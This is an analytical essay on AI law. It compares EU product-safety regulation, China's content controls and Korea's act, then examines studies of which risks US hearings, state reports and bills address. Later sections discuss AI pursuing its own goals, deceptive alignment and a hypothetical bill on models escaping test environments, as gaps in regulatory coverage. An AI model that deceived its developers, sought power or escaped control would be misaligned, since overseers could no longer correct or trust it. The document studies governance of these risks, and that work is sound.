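Suppose an illustrator earns $50,000 a year from book covers and magazine work. A company then trains an image generator only on pictures whose owners have agreed, which is close to what Adobe says it did with Firefly. The company pays $60 million for 100 million pictures, or 60 cents each. The illustrator has 500 pictures in the licensed library, so she receives $300. The next year her publishers use the generator for half the work they used to give her, and she loses $25,000. These figures are invented, but the gap between $300 and $25,000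 is realistic if a model needs a very large number of pictures and no single picture matters much.

She has no copyright claim. The company copied her pictures with permission, the new covers don't closely resemble any of them, and copyright does not protect a style. Market dilution comes closest to her complaint, but judges consider it only when deciding whether unlicensed copying was fair, and the company had a licence. A friend of hers who refused to license anything loses just as much work and doesn't get the $300.

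Whether she has been wronged is a judgement about who should bear the cost of a new technology, and copyright law gives legislators no way to make it. Few AI bills address lost income directly either. One could argue, perhaps rightly, that she has not been wronged, since the law let photographers take work from portrait painters.

A better answer from supporters of licensing is that she would have lost the commissions and received nothing if developers needed no permission. A duty to license gives owners a share of the revenue and the power to refuse, and it makes generated pictures somewhat more expensive. Owners can also bargain for other terms, such as a ban on prompts that name a living artist. Hendrix describes a brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, which argues that training licences are workable.

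The power to refuse a license is worth most to owners whom a developer can't easily replace, such as Thomson Reuters or a record label with a famous catalogue. It is worth little to one illustrator among a hundred thousand. Illustrators could license through a collective, as songwriters do, though antitrust law limits how far independent sellers may agree on prices. Many have also signed away their copyright, so the fee would go to the publisher, even if it has stopped hiring them. Studios usually own the copyright in American screenwriters' scripts too, but the screenwriters' union went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms that restrict how studios may use AI.

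## Product safety in Europe and content control in China

American legislators have mostly extended older law to AI one harm at a time. The European Union and China wanted broader rules, but they also built on law their officials knew well. The EU started from safety rules for goods such as toys and medical devices, and China started from rules on what people may publish online.

### The AI Act as a product law

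The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product-safety laws. The main enforcers, national bodies called market surveillance authorities, also came from product law.

Under the older method, legislators set broad requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child, and standards bodies work out the technical details. A manufacturer who follows the published standard is presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer checks the product or, for riskier goods, pays an independent body to check it, then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and can sell throughout the EU. Inspectors may test the goods later and order a recall.

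The EU's limited powers made this method attractive. The EU has no general authority to legislate on AI, but Article 114 of its treaty lets it harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* relied mainly on that article and warned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which could fragment the market. Chairs in King's study of House committees similarly gained new subjects by connecting them to subjects they already controlled.

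The European Union's final act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts AI mainly by how risky its use is. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Companies must disclose chatbots and deepfakes, but have few or no duties for a spam filter. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs independent safety checks, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit and border control. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

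### A hiring tool from design to recall

Suppose a Dutch company develops software that ranks job applicants, and a warehouse operator in Lyon wants to buy it. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers software intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

The company must first set up a risk-management system and keep it running for as long as the product is in use. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) breaks this duty into parts. The company identifies the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, tries to remove them through better design, adds controls for those that remain, and informs and trains users. If tests show that the ranking marks down applicants for career breaks and so rejects more women, the company must try to fix the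 ranking before relying on a warning in the manual. It must also check its training data, keep technical records, and design the software to log its operation and allow human oversight.

The next step is a conformity assessment, which verifies that the system meets all these requirements. For a hiring tool, the company does the assessment itself. Under the process described in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), the company then registers the tool in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the tool on the market. After that, it monitors the tool's performance and reports serious incidents. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment. Authorities can order the company to withdraw the tool, or fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

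The warehouse operator has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, and tell its workers' representatives and the applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role. She also benefits from tests that someone had to run before she applied, unlike an applicant under Colorado's 2026 act. A firm that builds a ranking tool only for itself is not exempt from these rules, because the European Union's (2024) definitions include supplying a system "for own use".

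The weakness is that the company assesses its own compliance. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, finds it strange that the draft act set weaker checks for threats to fundamental rights than for threats to physical safety, where an independent body often has to approve the product. The Commission argued that regulation was at an early stage and that internal checks could work if strong enforcement followed. This argument has some merit, since few outside bodies in 2021 would have known how to certify a hiring tool. But relying on internal checks makes the job applicant's protection depend on inspectors who may never look at the software.

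### What risk regulation brings with it

Kaminski places the AI Act within a wider turn towards risk regulation, which is meant to reduce harm across a population in advance and usually leaves compensation to other laws. She compares the draft act with voluntary frameworks from Singapore and from NIST, the American standards institute. All three rely on companies to assess and reduce the risks of their own systems. This approach suits harms that, like pollution, affect many people slightly and are hard to trace to one cause, so hardly anyone can win a lawsuit over them.

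Risk regulation also has what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", problems already familiar from other fields. Regulators tend to concentrate on what they can measure. An agency assessing facial recognition is more likely to reduce the error rate than to address the effects of being watched everywhere, and a more accurate system may make those effects worse. Regulators also struggle to admit ignorance. Kaminski recalls nuclear regulators who assumed that buried waste would stay where it was, although they knew they could not be sure. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through.

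Her deepest objection is that risk regulation assumes people should use the technology once someone has improved it. The AI Act partly meets this objection by banning some uses outright. Fry argues that nobody can calculate the likelihood or size of some AI harms. In those cases, putting a system in a risk tier is a political judgement, even if it looks like a measurement.

The act draws on more than product safety law. Kaminski also traces impact assessments to environmental, data-protection and human rights law. Product law supplied the act's sequence of steps and its enforcers, but it had rarely dealt with dignity or discrimination.

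### The delay of 2026

The older product-safety method works only if there are standards to follow, and the standards for high-risk AI were late. Writing a technical standard for how far a ranking may disadvantage women is much harder than specifying how much force a toy's small parts must withstand, because the question is partly legal and political. Several governments were also slow to set up their enforcement bodies.

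In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a delay. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the Commission first meant the new dates as the latest the rules could start, and would have let them start sooner if standards and guidance were ready. Legislators fixed the dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

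| What the rules cover | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with the new nudification ban from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
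| Listed high-risk uses, including hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If the Dutch company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Such concessions are common in product law, so that a factory doesn't have to scrap its stock overnight. For software, the exemption gives the seller a reason not to redesign an old ranking model, even if that would make it fairer.

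The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery back under machinery law. Manufacturers had faced both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the act's high-risk provisions no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Protection may end up much the same, but the change shows how strong the pull can be to regulate AI under established product law.

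### Making room for general-purpose models

A law that sorts AI systems by intended purpose is hard to apply to a model with many uses. The Dutch company can say what its hiring tool is for, but the developer of a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has no single use to declare. The 2021 draft had no category for such a model.

The examples that Commission officials gave in briefings suggest that they had purpose-built devices in mind. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention an inaudible sound, tuned by AI, that keeps truck drivers at the wheel longer than is safe, and a talking doll that encourages a child to attempt dangerous challenges. They pointed out in 2021 that a vendor could try to avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose system and letting the buyer configure it, since few vendors would admit to intending manipulation.

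Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, suggested excluding general-purpose systems from the act unless someone gave them a purpose it covered. By December 2022, the governments had instead agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, and left the details to the Commission. That would have extended the product method without replacing it, because developers would still have had to consider uses they could not list.

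In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November and argued for codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral in France. Negotiators reached an agreement in December, and European Sources Online records that the Parliament and the governments gave their formal approval in March and May 2024.

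The result is a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Much of the chapter still resembles the rules for a parts supplier. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists one annex on the technical documentation a developer must keep and another on the information it must give to firms that build the model into their own systems. The Dutch company could use such information to assess a hiring tool built on someone else's model.

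Product safety law fits less well when no firm builds a product between the AI developer and the user. If the Lyon manager, like the one in Denver, ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot, the warehouse may have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A firm that does so takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, though few warehouse managers would realize this.

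### From web pages to chatbots in China

Chinese regulators had less trouble with general-purpose models because their older law concerned what appears online, whatever produced it. In 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, banned nine kinds of online content, including material that endangers state security, spreads rumours or is obscene, and made internet companies responsible for stopping it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, later added rules for news sites, forums and livestreams. When software began to choose, and later to write, what people saw, the regulator extended that responsibility to cover the software.

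| Measures | In force | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Filing with the regulator; a way for users to turn off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media | January 2023 | Identity checks on users; labels; consent for editing a face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Responsibility for a model's output; rules on training data |
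| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible or audible labels; hidden marks in files; checks by platforms |

These measures cover more than politics. The 2022 rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", but they also restrict unfair price differences between customers and require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns the work. American legislators would probably address these subjects in three or four separate bills.

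The 2023 measures make the company behind a chatbot legally responsible as a "producer" of online content, a role that earlier rules created for people and organisations that post material. The regulator's first draft, published in April 2023, would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so this content-based law, like most consumer law, does not cover internal deployment.

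On paper, China would protect the invented grandfather who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice better than most countries would. A Chinese cloning service must verify the scammer's identity and prompt him to get the granddaughter's separate consent. It must also normally add an audible label to the recording, although it can provide an unlabelled copy on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record. The scammer could still lie about the consent, but the police would have a name to investigate. The EU's AI Act would not ordinarily class the service as high-risk, and the mark it requires, which only machines can read, would not help the grandfather over the telephone.

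The comparison reverses for hiring tools. China's content rules mostly don't cover them because they publish nothing. A rejected applicant in China would rely on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which gives people the right to an explanation of important automated decisions and the right to refuse decisions made solely by automation, much as the GDPR does.

### Filing and security assessment

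Two procedures give the Chinese measures much of their force. The first, algorithm filing, is a register. Within ten working days of launching a covered service, a company must tell the regulator what the service does and what kind of algorithm it uses, and submit its own risk assessment. The regulator publishes some of this information and issues a number that the company must display. Filing lets officials know which systems exist and whom to contact about them, though it is not formally a licence.

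In a security assessment, the company examines whether its service could spread forbidden content or help people organise, and submits the results to the authorities. Irigoyen and colleagues note that Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires both procedures for services with the capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise society. That test is copied almost word for word from a 2018 rule on forums, chat groups and similar services, just as Colorado's AI act copied the European phrase "legal or similarly significant effects".

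For public chatbots, the procedure works much like prior approval. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those put to it in a test. They need another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked. The second requirement stops developers from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive question. The standard also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights, but it puts violations of "core socialist values" first. The process is demanding, but officials had let 346 generative AI services through by March 2025.

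China's approach gives the state much more control over what a model may say than the European conformity assessment does. It does less to show whether a model works well for a particular job, because a chatbot can pass the refusal test and still give a nurse the wrong dose.

### Plans for a national law

China still has no single national law on AI. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. That year the national legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, another case of legislators revising an existing law when a new one was delayed.

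The plans revived in 2026. In early July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described an intention to move faster, and IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported a similar promise on July 31 from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

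Wang gave no date or draft text. Standards for the whole life cycle would presumably apply before a company offers its model to the public, the point at which the 2023 measures begin to apply. Wang also said that the law would draw on China's existing experience of governing AI, so filing and assessment will likely survive in some form.

### South Korea's mixture

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, borrows from several other laws. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk list and includes hiring, lending, health care and energy. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output, as in both the EU and China. Developers of models above a compute threshold must manage safety risks, a requirement closer to the newer laws on frontier models.

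The Korean act also promotes industry, with support for data centres, training data and start-ups. It bans no uses, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Legislators merged 19 bills to write the act, which helps explain why it combines regulation with support for industry. Korea took some of the act's main categories from abroad, which weakens any simple claim that a country's own legal past determines its AI law.

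### How much the older law explains

The copied wording is strong evidence that officials in Brussels and Beijing started from existing laws, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if those laws had been different. China's political system probably produced both the internet rules of 2000 and the chatbot rules of 2023. A government determined to control public speech would have wanted some control over chatbots even if it had never regulated a website. Politics explains less about Europe, because the United States is also a democracy and has no general product-safety law for AI.

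Differences in industry may also help explain the two approaches. China had very large consumer platforms whose recommendations already worried the authorities, while Europe had many makers of machinery and medical devices and few developers of frontier models. France and Germany became more cautious about regulating models once they had promising developers of their own, although their product law had not changed.

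Timing is probably not the best explanation for Europe's missing category. The Commission wrote its draft before most people had heard of large language models, but Chinese regulators approved their deep synthesis rules in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and those rules already covered computer-written text. A law about output could cover a new kind of generator without amendment, while Europe's law was about intended purpose and needed a new chapter. The older law that each set of rules extended seems to have mattered most, because it affected how much work lawmakers had to do when an unexpected technology appeared.

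The EU wrote the new chapter within about three years, so path dependence delayed the change without preventing it. China's planned law may provide a better test, because the legislature isn't limited to the internet regulator's remit and the economic planners now have a public role. If the draft applies the 2018 criterion of influence over public opinion to systems that publish nothing, such as a program that runs a power grid, habit will be the most likely reason.

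## What hearings and bills cover, as measured

Several researchers have gone through large sets of hearings, reports and bills to see which risks come up. A handful of well-known laws can't show which risks legislators usually overlook, since a different handful might suggest the opposite. The researchers find that American lawmakers write about privacy far more often than about AI systems that escape human direction. On several other risks, the results depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose and what they counted as coverage, which can range from a mention of the risk to an enforceable duty.

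### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. At the first, Altman proposed a licensing agency and Montgomery asked for rules on specific uses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted short passages from all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, into themes. Three beliefs about AI recurred in the testimony of technology companies, and senators often repeated them.

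One belief was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, though current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. Another belief was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie that won't go back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in development, although some experts had asked for one. The last belief, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies' AI promotes American values and that the country must keep its lead over China.

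These beliefs would make existing law more attractive. A senator who thinks nobody can halt AI, and that slowing it would help China, has little reason to consider limits on development and may settle for rules about use. Leach makes a similar argument about Blumenthal and the pause. But she did not count how often each belief came up or how often a witness disputed it, or trace the beliefs to any bill.

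Her figures for the witnesses also need checking. She writes in one place that 21 people testified, and in another that ten of sixteen participants represented industry. Her appendix lists 21 names and classes eight of them purely as technology industry. Including people with a mixed label, such as the academic Gary Marcus, raises the number to eleven, and including former employees, such as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, raises it to thirteen. The industry's share was therefore between 38 and 62 percent, which is large but hardly justifies her word "overwhelmingly". The companies also did not all have the same interests. Three of the eight industry witnesses ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media, and they testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. Still, the appendix lists nobody as a worker, a consumer or a person harmed by an AI system.

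Leach writes that AI models copy rather than learn and that the technology will never deliver what companies promise. The systems of 2026 have made that view much harder to defend. Her main complaint is that talk of future benefits draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and energy use. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that senators neglect future dangers, and the hearings partly support both. Altman said his worst fear was that his industry would do the world significant harm, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, subjects that already had older laws and organised interests.

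### Reports from eighteen states

Many state legislatures and governors have set up committees to study AI before deciding what to do about it. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found such committees in 31 states and collected the 18 reports they had published. Vermont's is from 2020, and most of the others are from 2023 and 2024. Fifteen reports gave responsible governance as a reason for the committee's work, eleven gave economic growth, and ten gave better government services.

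The researchers picked nine areas, such as health and education, and scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in each area. A report got no points for no mention, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion, so the 18 reports together could earn up to 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks in each area. Government services earned 30 points for benefits and 21 for risks, while health earned 23 and 17. In agriculture, the committees described benefits such as better crop yields but no risks.

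Migineishvili and colleagues then checked which of 24 risks each report mentioned, using a list that MIT researchers had compiled from 65 research documents. Eleven of the 18 reports mentioned unfair discrimination. Nine mentioned that AI may work less well for some groups, and nine mentioned that people may be unable to tell how a system reached its answer. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research documents did.

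The comparison with research exaggerates the gap. The 65 documents were chosen because they classify AI's risks, so they list many, while a committee that has to advise state agencies on buying chatbots may reasonably ignore most of them. The statistical cut-off was also lenient enough that about two of the 24 differences could appear significant by chance. The zero is more informative on its own, because these committees had months to think about AI in general and none of their reports raised the possibility that a system might work against the people who built it.

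Some details are less certain. One researcher did the matching, consulting the others when needed. The share of reports that mention cyberattacks and weapons is 13 percent in the text and 16 percent in the table. No whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 percent, so the table is probably right and three reports mentioned them.

Companies also had a large part in this work. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry's role may explain why the reports, according to Migineishvili and colleagues, treated AI's spread as inevitable, much as Leach's senators did. But companies probably didn't simply dictate the agenda, since the committees emphasized discrimination, and employers and software vendors have often opposed broad laws against it.

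### Counting bills

Bill counts are a better guide than hearings to what legislators try to do, because a committee can discuss a risk without anyone drafting a law about it. The widest count, more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, shows little about the bills' subjects, because a bill on AI-written campaign advertisements counts the same as one on rogue models.

Gluck and colleagues looked more closely at 210 state bills from that year, roughly a sixth of the total. They chose bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, which leaves out much of what states do about their own agencies. They sorted the bills by whether they concerned particular uses, such as health care, particular technologies, such as chatbots or frontier models, or liability. These categories help a company lawyer find the bills that apply to a product, but they are less useful for counting the bills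 that address a given danger, because a frontier-model bill and a chatbot bill can fall in the same category and address completely different harms.

Brennen's count by topic of the laws states enacted in the first half of 2026 shows far more on data centres and companion chatbots than on frontier models. But the number of laws is a crude measure, because one California statute can reach most of the leading American developers, while a dozen data-centre laws may each affect a few counties.

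Any count by topic also depends on the list of topics. Curl and Rozenshtein, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, offer legislators a list of six kinds of harm:

- misinformation and disinformation;
- bias in automated decisions;
- privacy and surveillance;
- economic harm and inequality from automation;
- security threats;
- psychological harm.

The list is explicitly incomplete. It omits environmental damage and the use of copyrighted works in training because it is meant to cover harms from using AI, not from making it. It also has no separate heading for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the direction of its developer or user and they can't readily stop it. The closest heading is security threats, which would group a model that evades its developer with a criminal who uses one to write malware.

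The headings also overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when a shop uses AI to charge customers different prices, it may invade their privacy by collecting the data, harm them economically through higher prices, and discriminate if the higher prices fall on one race or religion. A researcher who allows only one heading per bill has to choose among these, and will report less coverage from the same text than a researcher who allows three.

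States have legislated unevenly across the six kinds of harm. Nearly all have banned intimate deepfakes made without consent, and more than half have restricted deceptive AI-made material in election campaigns or required disclaimers on it. On economic harm from automation, Curl and Rozenshtein cite little besides Tennessee's law on imitated voices, and they expect no comprehensive legislation soon. A count of enacted laws can overstate protection because it might include laws that courts have blocked. Federal courts have blocked the election deepfake laws of Hawaii and California for restricting too much speech.

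### A language model reads a thousand documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to read the documents in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, bills, orders and standards. No small team could read every AI law and bill closely against a long list of risks. The model scored each document on the same 24 risks that Migineishvili and colleagues used, and recorded other details such as the industries involved.

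The team chose a model through a pilot that, according to CSET, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. By April 2026 the total was over 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Six documents is a small sample, and a model could agree with people on all six and still misread the budget bills and technical standards that make up part of the archive. In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said that a systematic validation was still under way and that the patterns were only indicative.

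The model originally scored each risk on a five-point scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), a summary of the April update, reports that the team switched to three points because the results were more reliable, and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident. A document now scores 1 if it never mentions the risk, 2 for "minimal" coverage (a few sentences at most, with no specific measures), and 3 for "good" coverage (usually at least a paragraph, with clear measures and procedures).

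The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, followed by risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and creativity, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

"Governance failure", which means that rules and oversight are too weak or too slow to keep up with AI, probably doesn't belong near the top of the leading risks. The model that scored the documents tended to count one as covering this risk just because it described a system of oversight, even though the model was instructed not to. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier page from the project, states that nobody should rely on the high score for this risk. The error matters for the rest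 of the map too, because official documents are full of phrases such as "risk management" that can make coverage look better than it is.

### AI pursuing its own goals

Loss of control appears in neither list. The closest of the 24 risks is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes systems that deceive people or seek power. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores coverage of this risk in 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Only 38 of them, or about 6 percent, mentioned the risk, and ten gave it good coverage. Toxic content and environmental harm were mentioned as often, and five of the 24 risks were mentioned less often.

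The federal scores are easier to judge beside the state committee reports.

| Risk | State committee reports that mention it, of 18 | Federal documents that mention it, of 684 | Federal documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 3 | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 8 | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud and scams | 8 | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 | 123 | 40 |
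| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 11 | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 3 | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 8 | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| Interacting AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More federal documents mentioned dangerous capabilities than discrimination. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as designing weapons or hacking, that could lead to mass harm. In the state reports, discrimination led by eleven to two. A likely reason is that Congress and federal agencies are responsible for defence, and 415 of the 684 federal documents mentioned national security. The federal counts do not fit the simple idea that lawmakers see only familiar harms, though an AI-designed weapon is a familiar kind of danger to a senator on a defence committee.

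The counts for fraud and weapons may also be swapped, because the appendix in Hung and colleagues' paper gives each risk the other's definition. If this is only a printing error, the counts in the table are unaffected. If the model used the swapped definitions, 160 is the count for weapons and 112 is the count for fraud. Either way, both counts are higher than the count for discrimination.

Hung and colleagues conclude that risks matching established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, are mentioned more often and are also likely to be treated in more practical detail. Their data support only the first claim. Coverage was good in 26 percent of the documents that mentioned privacy and 22 percent of those that mentioned security weaknesses, both below the median for the 23 risks that any document mentioned. The share for AI pursuing its own goals was also 26 percent. Federal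 documents that mention this risk therefore cover it about as thoroughly as privacy, although with only 38 documents, a few different scores would change the result.

The archive splits large acts into sections and counts each section as one document, so a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order. Many of the documents never became law or are no longer law. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, of the texts in the whole archive written as binding law, 44 percent are in force, 43 percent are defunct, and 12 percent are still proposals. Some of the ten federal documents with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals may therefore be bills that failed.

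Laws that apply to AI without mentioning it are mostly absent from the archive, which makes low scores hard to interpret. Hung and colleagues compared their results with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable different industries are to each of 24 risks. The median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of them, including fraud, but only 20 percent of the federal documents on AI fraud mentioned the industry. Many older laws already require banks to address fraud, so Congress may have seen less need to write about banks again. That explanation is less plausible for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, because no older statute dealt with it by name.

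### Twenty-one instruments, twenty-nine risks

The MIT scale gives more detailed texts higher scores, even if nothing enforces them. Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* used a scale that takes enforcement into account. A text scores 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it only mentions the risk, 2 if it contains specific provisions, which may be voluntary, and 3 if audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body back those provisions up. Franklin scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks each, and the 609 scores averaged 0.64.

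Franklin also grouped the risks into eight broader categories. In 58 percent of the pairs of a text and a category, the text did not address the category, and in another 30 percent it only mentioned it. Only 2 percent reached the top score, nearly all of them in the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

A low average does not by itself show that risks go unregulated. Suppose a country passed 29 strict laws, each covering a different one of the 29 risks and no other, and enforced them with inspections and fines. Every risk would have an enforceable law, yet the average score would be about 0.10, because each law would get 3 for its own subject and 0 for the other 28. A low average shows that few texts cover many risks, which is what one should expect of a law on online platforms. The better measure would be the highest score that any binding text in a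 given country achieves on each risk.

More surprisingly, alignment and control, which includes the danger that a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, had the highest average at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest at 0.30. In the federal documents, AI pursuing its own goals ranked near the bottom. The rankings differ mostly because the researchers chose different texts. Franklin picked texts partly for their relevance to the most capable AI and included the safety policies of the companies that build it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU's AI Act averaged 1.3. No company policy scored 3 on anything, because nobody outside the company can enforce it.

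Without the companies, alignment and control might not have come first. Franklin argues that the policies create a false sense of security because they are strong on technical safety but barely cover problems the companies may contribute to, such as lost jobs and market concentration. Even on control, almost no text required anyone to monitor for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The scores are one person's judgement, though Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them so that others could object.

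### One bill in three drafts

The same bill can get very different marks on the scales. Suppose a state senator worries about AI models escaping the closed computer systems where developers test them. A cautious draft of her bill says in its opening findings that advanced models may escape human control, and funds a university course. A second draft requires developers to report every escape to the attorney general within 15 days and lists what the report must contain, but sets no penalty. The strictest draft bars developers from running an escaped model again, even inside the company, until an outside tester has confirmed a fix, and sets a fine of $1 million a day. The scores below follow from applying the published scoring rules to this invented bill.

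| Draft | State committee study (mentioned or not) | MIT scale (1 to 3) | Franklin's scale (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | Mentioned | 2 | 1 |
| Duty to report, no penalty | Mentioned | 3 | 2 |
| Ban on running the model, with fines | Mentioned | 3 | 3 |

The three drafts get the same result under the method that Migineishvili and colleagues used. The MIT scale gives the findings draft a different score from the other two, but it scores the reporting duty and the ban the same. Franklin's scale gives all three different scores, but only because the reporting duty has no penalty. If the senator added a $500 fine for a late report, that draft would also score 3, like the ban, even though a developer could still file its report and switch the model back on the same afternoon.

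A provision's length can also distort its score. If the senator wrote her ban as one sentence, the language model might give it a 2, since good coverage normally takes a paragraph and clear procedures. A long reporting scheme would then score higher than a short prohibition. None of the scales measures what a developer would have to stop doing.

### Where the counts agree

American government texts rarely discuss AI pursuing its own goals. The topic was missing from all 18 state reports and from 94 percent of the federal documents. Different teams read the two sets by different methods, but they used the same list of risks, so a flaw in the list would affect both results. For instance, a bill could require developers to be able to shut a model down without stating the reason for the requirement, and a careful reader might then record no mention of the risk. But the language model used on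 the federal documents is known to find coverage where there is none, so the true share that discuss the risk is more likely to be below 6 percent than above it.

The evidence for a general preference for familiar harms is weaker. Privacy is covered fairly well almost everywhere, which fits that explanation. But discrimination is covered well in the state reports and only moderately in the federal documents, even though American law has prohibited it for decades. Inequality and worse jobs are also old concerns for legislators, yet only 5 percent of the federal documents mentioned them, fewer than mentioned dangerous capabilities. The harms a legislature writes about seem to depend on what its level of government is responsible for, as well as on how old the legal category is.

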